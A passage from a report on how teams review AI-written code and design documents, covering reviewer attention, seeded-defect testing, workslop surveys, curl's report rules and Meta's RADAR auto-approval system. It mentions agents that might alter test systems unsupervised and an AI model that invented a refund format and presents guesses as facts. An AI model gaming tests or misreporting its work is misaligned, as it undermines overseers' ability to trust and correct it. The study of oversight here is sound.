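The AI in this study is now outdated, and a current model would probably start the developers well above 42%. People wrote the programs under review, so only the comments were AI-generated. The study was also small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a seeded issue is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from about halving the odds to about doubling them. Only a larger experiment could rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

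### Experts judging AI-written security rules

Network intrusion detection software watches traffic and raises an alarm when something matches one of its rules. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had the open model DeepSeek-R1 70B write such rules. They then asked ten security specialists whether they would adopt particular rules and how confident they were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The specialists saw the layout and known vulnerabilities of the networks, which had 5, 10 or 18 machines.

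In the smallest network, 70% of the specialists judged the rule wrong, with an average confidence of 4.0. One specialist noticed that the rule monitored port 22, but the software it was meant to protect runs on port 2222. Another noticed that a rule's message described an attack on remote logins, but the rule checked for file-sharing traffic.

Results became less clear as the networks grew. The paper reports slight dips in accuracy and confidence in the next two scenarios. In the last, 60% accepted the rule, with a confidence of 3.3, and several commented on a single detail rather than the whole rule. The four specialists with at least three years' experience were harsher throughout, rejecting rules in 11 of 16 judgements with an average confidence of 4. Di Filippo and colleagues conclude that specialists found errors easily in small networks, but that all except the skilled struggled in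 large ones.

The data can't fully support this, because the study had no answer key and counted a rule as "correct" if the specialist would adopt it. Each scenario also used different rules, so the 60% who accepted the last one may have done so because it was better or because they missed its faults. But six of the ten specialists accepted the last rule and four rejected it, so if the rule was either fit to use or not, at least four were wrong. By the same reasoning, at least three were wrong about the first rule, on the small network where confidence was highest.

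A team can check its reviewers by having two engineers independently review the same document, such as a threat model. If one approves it and the other finds a serious gap, one of them is mistaken, and the team learns this without knowing the right answer in advance. Agreement proves much less, since both may have missed the same thing.

Both experiments used short texts that a specialist could read in one sitting. A long design document can look complete and still be wrong in ways that neither experiment tested.

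### Attention when errors are rare

Participants in an experiment expect to find errors, but a reviewer at work may go weeks without finding a serious one. Suppose one design document in 50 contains a serious error, and the engineer at the ticket service reviews 10 a week and catches half of the flawed ones. She will find a serious error about once every ten weeks. If she began to skim and caught fewer, she would be unlikely to notice, because she already finds none in most weeks.

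Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a general problem with automation, because people become complacent and lose track of what a system is doing when it seldom needs correcting. They also point to approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly authorise an agent's actions stop looking at what they approve. Better agents make both problems worse because reviewers have fewer errors to find.

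But rarer errors also do less damage in total. If 2% of drafts have a serious error and a reviewer approves them all unread, 2% of the approved drafts have a serious error. If 20% of drafts have one and the reviewer catches half of those, the figure is 11%. Reviewers' loss of attention matters most when a single missed error could do great damage, as in a system that stores card numbers.

Field data conflict on whether reviewers of agents' code become less careful. Yu and colleagues found that the same reviewers approved more and commented less over time. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones.

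Both findings may be right, since more people may be looking at agents' pull requests while each person reads them less closely. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their results depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. If that developer counts as the author, much of this review is people checking their own work. Neither study measured how many errors the reviewers missed.

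### Does supervising AI wear away the skill?

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that supervising AI damages the abilities needed to supervise it. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", a phrase Newman and colleagues credit to them. The argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in.

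Approvals may also create a feedback loop, because developers train AI systems partly on what users approve. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training rewards the system for producing more of them, and reviewing becomes even shallower.

Their position paper reports no experiment. It addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Its reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often many in quick succession. That is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that anyone's skill has declined.

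*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises the experiment closest to engineering, by Shen and Tamkin. Professional software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. In the screen recordings, handing the work over to the AI was associated with lower scores, while people who stayed engaged kept more of what they learned. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may have differed in other ways.

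Two experiments on simpler tasks had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions. One group had GPT-5, preloaded with the answers, for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. This group did worse than the control group on the last three problems and persisted less. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone. How much they learned depended more on how much reasoning they did themselves than on how often they asked for help.

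Other experiments found that using AI did not harm people's later performance without it, or improved it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI to explain things but faded for those who had it write for them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had used AI in a board game did no reliably better or worse without it, but they rated their own success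 higher than the control group did. So a team should not rely on reviewers' own sense of how well they are doing.

The results differ partly because people used AI in different ways. A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues is the best evidence for this because the researchers, not the students, chose the kind of help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that unrestricted AI help with mathematics lowered students' later unaided scores, while an AI tutor that guided students largely avoided this harm.

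Nearly all of these studies tested how well people learn something new, but the worry about senior reviewers is that they will lose a skill they already have. The closest evidence is observational and comes from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not.

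The claim that overseeing AI erodes the overseer's skills is unproven for experienced engineers. There is stronger evidence that people learn less from a task when they hand it to AI, which is a problem for the junior engineers who will one day review payment designs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Each engineer at the ticket service could draft one design document a quarter this way, which would take little time and help with either problem.

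### Testing reviewers with seeded defects

A team can measure how much its reviewers catch by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, in documents. The estimate depends on reviewers being as likely to find a planted error as a real one.

Suppose the reviewers at the ticket service find 12 of 20 seeded errors, or 60%, and also find 9 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real errors, and they missed 6.

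With only 20 seeds, this is a rough estimate. Reviewers could plausibly have found 12 with a true detection rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. There could then be 12 to 23 real errors, of which reviewers missed 3 to 14. The estimate is good enough to distinguish a team that catches most errors from one that catches few, but a rise from 60% to 65% between quarters isn't evidence that reviewers improved.

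The estimate will be too optimistic if the seeds are easier to find than real errors. If reviewers catch 60% of the seeds but only 45% of the real errors, the 9 real errors they found came from a total of 20, and they missed 11, almost twice the estimate of 6. The estimate will probably err in this direction because the easiest seeds to invent are wrong numbers and contradictions, which a careful reader can spot on the page. The most damaging errors in a design are often omissions or false statements about the existing system.

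The best seeds are therefore copies of the team's own escaped defects, errors that once passed review and came to light later. For the payment documents, someone could

- delete the rule for refunding one ticket out of four
- remove skimming from the threat model, along with the defences against it
- state that the seat-reservation system can handle a load that once froze it
- schedule refunds for the hour when the finance department closes its books.

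Tufano and colleagues based their seeded errors on a published classification of the issues that reviewers find in real code. A second person should also check that each seeded error is a real error and fits the surrounding text. For example, a gap in the numbering would reveal that a section had been deleted.

It is better to spread the seeded errors out, because reviewers who find five on the first page will search the rest more carefully than they normally would. An engineer who reviews 10 documents a week reads 130 in a quarter, so 20 seeds per quarter would put one in about every six or seven documents. The team should tell reviewers that it uses seeds, but not which documents contain them. It should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything will find every seed.

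The same method can show whether reviewers treat agents' drafts differently, and a team could copy the design used in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026). The researchers put faults into code that people had written before AI coding tools became common. They then labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool for some participants and left the same passages unlabelled for others. Because the text is identical, any difference in what the two groups find comes from the label.

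### Keeping seeds out of released work

A planted error that reaches customers would do more harm than the test could justify, so the team should never edit the real document. Someone other than the author and the reviewer makes a copy, plants the error in it and records the exact change in a register that the reviewer can't see. The clean original stays locked until the test is over.

An approval of a seeded copy must not count as a sign-off. As soon as the reviewer submits her verdict, the person who planted the error reveals it, whether or not she found it. That person also transfers her comments on real problems to the original. The reviewer then approves or rejects the original. Before anyone builds from the document, a program can compare it with the register and block it if it contains a seeded passage.

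Agents add a risk that older seeding schemes didn't have, because an agent that searches the company's files may find the seeded copy and write code from it. The team should keep seeded copies where agents can't read them, and should seed code only in branches that nobody has permission to merge.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may use the data to judge performance, and that people will adjust their work to score well. Reviewers who fear for their bonus will look for seeded errors and neglect everything else. Results for the whole team are enough to estimate the detection rate. If a reviewer misses seeded errors, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining.

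### Which remedies have evidence behind them

If reviewers miss too many errors, the best-supported remedy is to add a second reader who works independently. If two people each catch half of the errors, and what one finds has no bearing on what the other finds, together they catch 75%. Real pairs catch less, because some errors are easy and both readers find them. Tufano and colleagues give an example in which three developers reviewed the same number-conversion program without AI. In total, they reported eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned. Another three developers, who were given GPT-4's review, reported only three such issues. A second reader adds most when neither reader has seen the AI's comments or the other's.

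Two readers also let a team estimate missed errors without planting any. Suppose one finds 10 errors, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second reader found 4 of the first reader's 10, or 40%, so her 8 are probably about 40% of a total of 20. Together they found 14 and by this estimate missed 6. This estimate is too optimistic as well, because the easy errors turn up on both lists and make the readers look more thorough than they are. A second reader doubles the reviewing time, so a team short of senior engineers can use one only for its most important documents.

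Indirect evidence supports writing down a judgement before seeing the AI's. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted her own comments. Their results are a good reason to try this, but they didn't test it. It takes almost no extra effort: the engineer reads the payment design, writes down her verdict and main concerns, and only then opens the AI's comments. Reviewers may not like working this way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the company WirelessCar that measured developers' preferences but not which problems they caught. Developers mostly preferred a tool that gave them the AI's review at the start to one they had to ask, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

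Time limits have weaker support. Fagan's two-hour limit on meetings rests on what he observed in practice in the 1970s. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks and shifts for people who oversee agents, but report no trial of either. Capping session length still seems sensible. A minimum time per document is less useful, because a reviewer can leave the document open while doing something else. A better check is whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, which Mitchell and colleagues list as a possible sign of fading attention.

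Neither Tufano's experiment nor Di Filippo's tested checklists. The older finding that formality made reviews take longer without catching more defects is a reason not to expect much from a long checklist. A short list of specific checks looks more promising. The specialist caught the wrong port by comparing the rule with what he knew about the network, and "compare every port with the inventory" would prompt others to do the same. Mitchell and colleagues suggest broader questions, such as which assumption an approval rests on. But a checklist directs reviewers' attention, as an AI's comments do, and they may stop looking when they reach the end. At the ticket service, the engineer could read the threat model and write down the attacks she would expect before she opens the checklist.

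## Reducing what reaches senior reviewers

An author who submits an agent's draft without reading it saves time but takes up more of the reviewers' time. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026) describes a bug fix that an agent writes in 3 minutes instead of 30. The author can spend the other 27 minutes reading it, or send it unread to a colleague, who still takes five hours to return it. Most of that time is waiting, so the example overstates the reviewer's effort per fix and understates how fast agents can fill a reviewer's day.

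The loss grows with the number of readers. Suppose an author at the ticket service saves an hour by not reading a draft, and its padding and errors take each of four reviewers an extra 30 minutes. The reviewers lose two hours in total to save the author one. With a single reviewer, the team would save 30 minutes overall, but it would use a senior engineer's time to save someone else's. Apenwarr, who runs the software company Tailscale, also argues that people check their own work less when they know an inspector comes after them.

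### Surveys of workslop

Researchers at Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a workplace coaching and training company, coined the word "workslop" for AI-made work that looks finished but leaves the thinking to whoever receives it. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers in 2025. Forty percent had received workslop in the past month, and each incident took about two hours to deal with. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*, respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop.

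BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 per employee a month, and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 40% of employees who received workslop, since $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to $22 million a year.

These findings rely on recipients' memories and their guesses about whether a colleague had used AI. The published figures include no comparison with careless work that people wrote themselves, which also takes time to clean up. The respondents were desk workers in general, not engineers specifically. BetterUp also sells a remedy for the problem. The survey is decent evidence that many people have had the experience, but we can't infer much from it about the effect on an engineering team.

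In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9% of the sample) made the same complaint, that AI had moved work to the recipient. Fourteen objected to senders who label a text as AI-generated and ask the reader to verify it, which one called subcontracting.

### The Microsoft study

Newman and colleagues give the most detailed account of what reviewers experience. They first interviewed 24 developers at their company for 50 minutes each, choosing most of them because they were among the most active reviewers in two large code repositories. In July and August 2026, they then surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code, and 2,590 responded. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review.

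More respondents said that keeping up with the volume had become harder since authors began using AI (56%) than said it had become easier (22%). The table shows some of the other burdens. Its last two columns are based on only 242 to 317 people per question.

| Reviewer's experience | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
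| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The same mistakes appeared in several changes | 23% | 24% | 32% |

Descriptions of changes lack context less often, perhaps because agents always write one, but reviewers spend more effort understanding poorly explained changes. Interviewees complained about repeated mistakes and ignored comments, while survey respondents said both had become rarer. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads see more of these problems. If so, the survey averages understate what senior reviewers face.

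In the paper's table, 44% of respondents also agreed that authors discuss design less before they submit, and 20% disagreed. The paper's text gives 56% and 15%, but those are the table's figures for a neighbouring question. The text is probably a mistake, so 44% is the safer number.

Respondents then picked the two most helpful strategies among those they had used or seen used.

| Strategy | Used or seen used | Among the two most helpful |
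|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| Someone documents unwritten knowledge of the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| The change must be ready before anyone is asked to review | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
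| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Review training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |

A strategy that few teams use can't score highly in the last column. Dividing that column by the one before it shows roughly what share of the people who knew a strategy chose it: about 72% for context on intent, 66% for self-review, 61% for size limits and 35% for more reviewing hours. Training scores highest, at about 83%, but this calculation favours rare strategies because someone who had seen only two strategies had little to choose from. These figures all reflect opinions about code review, and nobody measured whether the strategies reduced the load.

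Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't, and developers who saw more AI comments found it no easier.

This does not show that AI review fails, because people with heavy loads may be more likely to adopt it. Suppose people rate their difficulty from 0 to 10. Those with heavy loads start at 8, adopt AI and drop to 6, while those with light loads stay at 3 and do not adopt it. A survey would find that AI users have twice as much difficulty, although AI had helped every one of them. Several interviewees did take up AI because they were overwhelmed. Also, only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so a benefit that reached nearly everyone would not show up as a difference between respondents. Most respondents believed that AI had made their reviews better (78%, against 4% who said worse) and faster (68% against 11%).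 Still, the reported difficulty suggests that adopting AI review is not enough to keep up with the volume.

### What happened when curl restricted submissions

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, changed their rules for submitting security reports several times in 2026 and published the results. In these reports, outsiders claim to have found a vulnerability. As with design documents, an agent can write one in minutes, but an expert has to check it.

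In May 2026, curl's founder, Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he was spending almost all his days on such reports. The trouble had begun with bad reports. curl had paid rewards for vulnerabilities since 2019, and the share of reports that proved to be real was over 15% in most years but fell below 5% in 2025. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Fewer reports arrived, but Stenberg noted in his *Daniel's week* letter of 12 February 2026 that the move to GitHub might have been the reason. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

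Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and the confirmed share recovered to 15 or 16% (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Nearly all the reports were AI-assisted. For every 100 reports that arrived in 2025, fewer than 5 were real. About 200 now arrived in the same length of time, and about 30 of them were real. The number of real vulnerabilities had therefore risen at least sixfold, and each one needed a fix and a public notice.

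Better AI tools probably explain much of the recovery in quality. The tools improved in the same months, and maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Ending the rewards may also have driven away people who sent invented reports.

For July, curl stopped accepting reports except from customers with paid support contracts. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers used the time to rest and to review waiting code changes. They feared an avalanche of reports when they reopened in August, but only seven came in the first week, one of them real, according to Stenberg's letter of 8 August 2026. The relief was short, as Stenberg's letter of 5 September 2026 mentions another pause in assessing reports just before a release, and the October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

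Rules that discourage bad submissions reduce the load only while many submissions are bad. Once most submissions are worth reading, the team needs more reviewers or has to decide which submissions to leave unread. In late October, the curl project began requiring reporters to file less severe vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders could help assess them.

### What authors do before submitting

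A team can ask authors for five things before a draft reaches a senior reviewer. Nobody has tested any of them on design documents in a controlled trial, so the support for them comes from reviewers' opinions and individual cases.

Authors should read a draft and be able to defend it before sending it to senior reviewers. In *Your Claude Wrote a Spec. My Claude TLDR'd It*, Smith describes building a tool that submitted credit card refunds. The AI model Claude wrote a 20-page plan and made up a format for the refunds on page 12, in a part that Smith only skimmed. His team sent test refunds in that format, and the data team had to repair the records. Smith now reads everything before he sends it.

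An author can claim to have read a draft without having read it. The tianpan.co essay proposes a 30-minute meeting in which the author presents nothing and reviewers ask questions. An author could prepare the night before, but only by reading the document, which is the main purpose of the requirement. For 10 documents a week, these meetings would take 5 of the engineer's 8 reviewing hours. A less senior colleague could instead ask the author three questions before submission, and the team could keep the full meeting for its largest decisions.

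The second requirement is that the author write a page stating the decision they want. Developers in the Microsoft study rated context on intent among the most helpful strategies, and Stenberg says that a good report to curl opens with a short explanation by a person. The tianpan.co essay recommends that authors name the hardest trade-off, the best argument against the design and the measure that would show it had failed. An agent can write all of this too, and it can produce a good page that leaves out a decision made later in the draft. The team should therefore treat anything missing from the page as not approved.

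A length limit makes both of these duties easier to meet. Oversized changes were the most frequent burden in the Microsoft study, and Stenberg's letter of 27 December 2025 mentions a 736-line security report that a summary could have replaced. Smith tells Claude to write at most three paragraphs and to leave out details that nobody has discussed. Authors can get round a limit by moving text into appendices or splitting one design into four documents that join the queue separately, so the limit should apply to the combined length of everything needed for one decision. If the limit is too tight, an author may cut necessary details, such as the rule for partial refunds, to make the text fit.

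The author should also mark what the agent assumed. Smith has Claude replace assumptions with questions, such as "How should we handle failures here?" A general statement that AI helped is less useful. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed found these disclosures unhelpful. LWN, a news site for open-source software, reports that when curl asked people submitting reports to declare their use of AI, they did so for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Marks on single statements are easier to check, because the reviewer can pick one labelled "confirmed with finance" and ask finance. But the agent may present a guess as a fact, and an author in a hurry will not notice that the mark is missing.

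Finally, the author should run checks before submitting. For a design document, a program can confirm that the files it names exist and that its totals add up, and an AI reviewer can raise objections for the author to answer. In the Microsoft study, 69% of participants had used or seen an AI review step before human review, and developers ranked it as the most helpful way to use AI in review. One engineering manager in the study repeats the AI review himself to check that the author did it. The author could still let the agent answer the objections, so a reviewer at the ticket service could pick one and ask the author why the answer settles it.

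### What the team refuses

A cap on open documents per author keeps the review queue from growing without limit, whether the drafts are good or bad. If 12 authors may each have one document open and the reviewers finish 10 a week, the average time in review is at most 1.2 weeks, by Little's law.

The support for a cap is this arithmetic, which doesn't count the drafts waiting with their authors. Those authors have to choose which draft matters most, which they know better than the reviewer does. They can evade the cap by submitting under a colleague's name or by putting three decisions in one document. A document sent back for changes should still count as open, or authors will submit rough drafts to hold a place. Managers can also undermine the cap. One developer told Newman and colleagues about needing to merge three changes a week.

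Reviewers also need permission to reject a document without reading all of it. In the Microsoft study, 41% of respondents said they now look over a change first to decide whether to review it in depth, wait for the author or skip it. If the engineer spends 3 minutes on the first page of each of the week's 16 documents, that takes 48 minutes, as long as one full review, and leaves her time for nine full reviews. She has to send back the other seven to keep up, and if their authors fix and resubmit them all, she falls behind again.

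An author can meet every rule in form only, or complain to a manager that the reviewer is being obstructive. It helps if the reviewer names the missing item, such as "no decision stated", from a list the manager has already agreed to. That list should not include "an agent wrote this". Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an AI scanner run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November 2026. Only 5 were vulnerabilities, but another 36 were ordinary bugs, so rejecting the reports because an AI produced them would have discarded 41 real problems.

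### From twelve pages to one

Suppose an agent at the ticket service drafts a 12-page, 5,000-word design for refunding single tickets online. Three pages describe database fields, and four cover logging, deployment and monitoring, which nobody asked for. The agent also writes that customers get back their share of the booking fee (page 3), invents a format for refund references much like the one in Smith's plan (page 5), and schedules refunds for 11 p.m. (page 8).

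The author reads all of it in about 25 minutes, asking whether each statement is a decision someone made, a fact that can be checked, or something the agent added to fill a gap. The author calls the finance department and learns that the reference format is wrong and that 11 p.m. is when the books close. The author then writes this page.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision sought by Thursday | When a customer returns one ticket out of four, do we refund a quarter of the $8 booking fee or none of it? |
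| Recommendation | Refund $2. The box office already does this for tickets returned in person. |
| Alternative | Keep the fee. This is simpler to build, but online customers would get less than customers at the window. |
| Strongest objection | The payment company keeps its charge on refunded tickets, so we lose money on each return. |
| Checked | Finance supplied the reference format on Monday and asked for refunds to run at 6 a.m. |
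| Assumed | The payment company allows several partial refunds on one order. Nobody has tested this. |
| Sign of failure | In the first month, staff have to correct more than 1 refund in 200 by hand. |
| Not part of this approval | Database fields, logging, deployment and monitoring. |

A senior reviewer can read this in about a minute and see what to argue about. She might refuse to decide until someone has tested two partial refunds on one order, which would take an afternoon. She can open the long draft if she needs a detail.

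The team saves little time overall. Three reviewers would have spent 75 minutes reading the draft once, while the author may spend an hour reading it, calling finance and writing the page. But the person who wanted the design does that work, and the call to finance caught two errors that reviewers might have skimmed past.

The page contains only what the author noticed. The reviewer can test this by opening the draft at a random page and asking where one detail came from. The author also has to correct or delete the wrong passages in the 12-page draft, because an agent that later builds the feature may work from it and use the invented format anyway.

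## Deciding which documents a person must read

Even if authors clean up their drafts and the team caps submissions, senior engineers may receive more worthwhile documents than they can read carefully. Triage means sorting documents by risk to decide who reads each one and how closely, so that the team chooses which ones go unread.

Meta has published a detailed account of how it triages code changes. Its RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) approves some of them without a human reviewer.

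### How RADAR approves a change

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the growth in code that led Meta to automate the review of low-risk changes. Over a year, the amount of significant code in each change that people merged rose by 105.9%. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code as before. The share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

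RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Each source has its own entry conditions and its own threshold on a risk score, which ranks changes by how likely they are to cause an incident.

| Source of the change | Entry conditions | Changes the risk score lets through |
|---|---|---|
| A script that makes the same fixed edit everywhere | People approve the script once | All (no score) |
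| AI that rewrites code in bulk | People vet the setup | Usually the safest 20% |
| An agent that follows a stored prompt | The prompt has caused no incidents in 60 days, and few reverts or rejections | The safest 20%, or 50% for prompts with a strong record |
| A person | The author has an eligible job or enough recent changes, and belongs to an on-call rotation | The safest 5% by default |

Fixed rules then exclude sensitive work, so a person reviews open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law and code that already needs an extra review. RADAR also excludes human-written changes that touch certain files or contain certain phrases. Meta permanently bars stored prompts that have caused incidents, and it bars prompts with words such as "test" in their names so that agents don't alter the test system unsupervised.

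An AI reviewer reads most of the changes that remain, but skips the fixed scripts. It looks for safe categories, such as deleting unused code, tidying the format or adding tests, and for warning signs, such as logic errors, security holes or large structural changes. It approves a change only if every part is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any warning sign sends the change to a person. The change must also pass automatic checks, such as builds and tests. The AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code, and a high confidence score would not reveal them.

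Several limits apply even to changes that pass. Each stored prompt has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Changes from bots wait for a set period before they merge, and a person can reject them while they wait. If one use of RADAR causes an incident, Meta can pause that use without stopping the rest. When a change written by a person passes, the author can merge it at once and have a colleague read it later. A change that also passes a stricter check can skip the later reading. The author can always ask for a human reviewer instead.

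Each part of the company can adjust these settings. One has loosened the threshold so far that the risk score effectively no longer filters its bots' changes, which leaves more of the screening to the AI reviewer.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it had reviewed as many as 25,000 in a day.

### What a risk score leaves unread

Meta first built its risk score for code freezes. These are periods, such as the holiday shopping season, when it used to block changes because an outage would do the most harm. The score let it block only the riskiest changes. According to Meta (2025), the company now uses its risk tools in 19 ways.

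Adams and colleagues illustrate the score with an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company has 10,000 changes, 20 of which would cause incidents. People read the 1,000 flagged changes, which include 12 of those 20, and nobody reads the 9,000 that include the other 8.

Flagging a harmful change stops it only if the reviewer notices the fault. If reviewers notice half of the faults in what they read, they stop 6 harmful changes by reading only the flagged tenth, compared with 10 by reading everything. The company has to decide whether sparing reviewers from reading 9,000 changes justifies letting four more harmful ones through.

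The 60% figure is an illustration, and Meta's earlier published results were lower. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of several models on past changes. Each flagged the riskiest 10% of changes. The model then in use caught 27.9% of the changes that caused severe incidents. The best new model, a language model trained on Meta's past changes, caught 1.52 times as many, or about 42%. At that rate, 11 or 12 of the 20 harmful changes would go unread. Meta's risk scoring may have improved since, but a team should calculate with its own measured rate.

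Such scores also exist outside Meta. *DRS-OSS* (2025) presents a free tool that estimates the risk of a code change from its text, description and measures such as size. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Prime Video, describes a method that predicts risk from the code change alone, so it also works for new projects with no history.

### Why low incident rates don't settle the safety question

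Adams and colleagues report that the changes RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. They conclude that Meta can relieve the review bottleneck this way without compromising safety.

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so their incident rate should be low whoever reviews them. In a study by Abreu and colleagues, the half of all changes that the best model rated riskier included about 89% of those that caused incidents. The safer half therefore had about an eighth of the riskier half's incident rate, although people normally reviewed both. RADAR can approve changes from that whole safer half for its most trusted prompts. For other sources it usually selects more strictly, and it also excludes sensitive code and anything the AI reviewer flags as suspicious. This selection could produce a ratio well below an eighth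 even if the automated review were worse than a person's.

Another problem is that the paper reports reverts and incidents as a share of the changes RADAR reviewed, but RADAR merged only 62% of those. If the rest were never merged, they could not have caused harm, and the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. If people reviewed and merged them later, the rates partly reflect human review.

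According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the wording is unclear. This evidence is more direct and relevant than the ratios, but it relies on hindsight and leaves out defects that never became incidents.

In a fair test, Meta would send human reviewers a random half of the changes that RADAR is ready to approve and let RADAR approve the rest. Suppose 9 in 10,000 such changes cause an incident after human review. Meta would then need about 26,000 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance level. RADAR reviews up to 25,000 changes a day, so the test might take less than a week.

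*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a trial at Meta of 15,794 code changes from the riskiest 5%. Meta randomly assigned about half of them an extra reviewer and a warning before merging. Reviewers of those changes wrote 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more of the changes. The time from publishing a change to merging it rose by less than 0.5%. The trial did not measure incidents, so it shows only that people examined the changes more closely.

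### The relaxed threshold and the "330%" reduction

During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify, up from 25%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that the new threshold increased automation without making it less safe. But they give no approval rate from before the change, so we can't tell how much it rose. Their safety figures also cover the whole rollout, and an average over both periods could hide an increase in incidents after the threshold changed. They acknowledge that other rules and models may have changed at the same time.

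The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes, but no time can fall by more than 100%. DX, which publishes a newsletter on developer productivity, interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, which would be a reduction of about 70%. The figure may instead mean that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of 77%.

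The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was only 35% lower. Even if review had taken all of the original 10 hours, a 35% cut would save only 3.5 hours, so most of the difference probably arose outside review. RADAR's changes are simpler, and their authors may have had less to revise, which would also make them faster regardless of who reviewed them.

### Criteria for documents

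Design documents have no comparable score. Meta could train a model to score code changes because it records which change triggered each outage. Few teams record which sentence in a specification led to a failure, and a team that handles 100 documents a week might trace only a handful of failures a year, too few to train a model. Such a team can instead write down criteria that anyone can apply.

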